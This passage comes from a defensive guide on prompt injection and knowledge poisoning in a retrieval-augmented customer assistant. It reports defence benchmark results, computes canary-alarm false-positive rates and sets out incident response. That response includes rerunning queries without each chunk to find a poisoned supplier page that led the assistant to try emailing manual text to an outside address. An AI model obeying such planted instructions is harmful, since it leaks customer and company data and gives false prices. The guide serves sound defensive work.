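- Attacks written by a model trained to attack agents succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 57% with no defence. The agent completed only 26% of its tasks under these attacks. DRIFT completed 43% but let 6.4% of the attacks through.

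None of these attackers adapted to SPILLWAY's responses. The fixed rules that admit extra targets and the judge's decisions most need testing against attackers that do, as *SPILLWAY* acknowledges. The target check also ignores a message's content, so it would let the assistant send the right customer a false price.

### Most alarms will be false

If p is the share of queries that are attacks, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

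share of alarms that are real = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

On its medical test system, CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary extraction attempts and raised false alarms on 0.13% of harmless questions. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, a million queries contain 100 attacks, and the system detects about 99 of them. The other 999,900 queries produce about 1,300 false alarms, so only about 7% of all alarms are real.

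| Attacks | Real alarms per million queries | False alarms per million queries | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,920 | 1,287 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 992 | 1,299 | 43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,300 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,300 | 0.8% |

At one attack in 10,000, detecting every attack would still leave the share of alarms that are real at 7%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise that share to 43%, so a firm with a detector this good should reduce false alarms first.

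False alarms matter more at higher volume. If the pump firm handles 20,000 questions a month, it can expect about 26 false alarms and two real ones, and an engineer could read them all. A service with a million queries a day would get 1,400 alarms daily, and reading them at ten minutes each would take 233 hours of work.

A second check can narrow down the alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms but only 5% of the false ones, about 89 real and 65 false alarms remain, so 58% are real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Repeating the string search would add nothing, but looking at the customer's other questions might help.

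### From an alarm to its cause

With about 13 false alarms for every real one, the firm shouldn't close an account or delete a supplier's page after a single alarm. It should start with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false.

The software can stop the output automatically after every alarm. It should hold the reply, cancel any pending tool calls and pass the question to a member of staff. A false alarm then only makes one customer wait briefly. If an email went out before the alarm, an engineer needs to know at once, because stopping the reply won't recall the email.

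The software should also save the record automatically, since the supplier's page may have changed by the time anyone looks. The record should include the question, the original and filtered chunks, the deleted text, the reply, the tool calls and the model version. It will contain customers' details, so the firm should restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it.

#### Rerunning the question without each chunk

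If an alarm looks real, an engineer can repeat the question with one chunk missing at a time. The tools should be dummies that record each request without carrying it out, and each version needs several runs. Suppose the assistant had tried to email a passage of the manual to an outside address:

| Chunks in the prompt | Runs in which it tries to email the outside address |
|---|---|
| All five | 8 of 10 |
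| Without the manual's passage on fitting a seal | 8 of 10 |
| Without the maintenance schedule | 7 of 10 |
| Without the parts list | 9 of 10 |
| Without the warranty terms | 8 of 10 |
| Without the supplier's page | 0 of 10 |

The supplier's page is almost certainly the cause. The engineer has to count attempts to send the email, not appearances of the original canary string. That string was in the passage on fitting a seal, so removing the passage would remove the string and seem to solve the problem.

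If the attempts continue no matter which chunk is removed, the customer's own question may be responsible, or two chunks may contain the same instruction. Running the question with each chunk alone, and then with none, helps tell these apart. Ten runs may be too few to detect a weaker attack. If the assistant obeys 30% of the time, there is about a 3% chance that it won't obey in any of ten runs.

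Researchers have built more efficient ways to trace a bad answer, mainly for knowledge poisoning. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which identifies the texts responsible for a wrong answer. Because removing one poisoned chunk can let another into the top results, it then retrieves again and repeats the process until no poisoned texts remain there. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) proposes a system that traces a logged answer to a chunk and then to a short stretch of characters within it, without access to the model's internals. This could let the firm remove the planted sentence and keep the guarantee.

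Both methods start from an answer that somebody already suspects. TRACE, from *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), needs no suspected answer and looks for whatever answer the poisoned documents are promoting. In the paper's own comparison, it detected poisoning better than RAGForensics and took less time per question. It might therefore help with the false price on the supplier's page, which sets off no canary alarm.

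#### Quarantining the source

Once the reruns point to the supplier's page, the firm should stop the retriever from fetching any chunk of it, but keep the copy as evidence. If the firm has an earlier version it trusts, it can use that instead so customers can still find out about the two-year guarantee. It should also search its index for the same instruction on other pages.

An engineer can then use the log to find earlier conversations that included the poisoned page. The engineer should check the tool calls in each of them, because the assistant may have sent out other customers' records without setting off an alarm. The firm should also telephone the supplier, using a number from the firm's own records rather than one from the page.

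After the supplier repairs the page, the engineer can rerun the saved question on the new version before putting it back into use. The planted sentence should go into the filter's test set, since the filter missed it.
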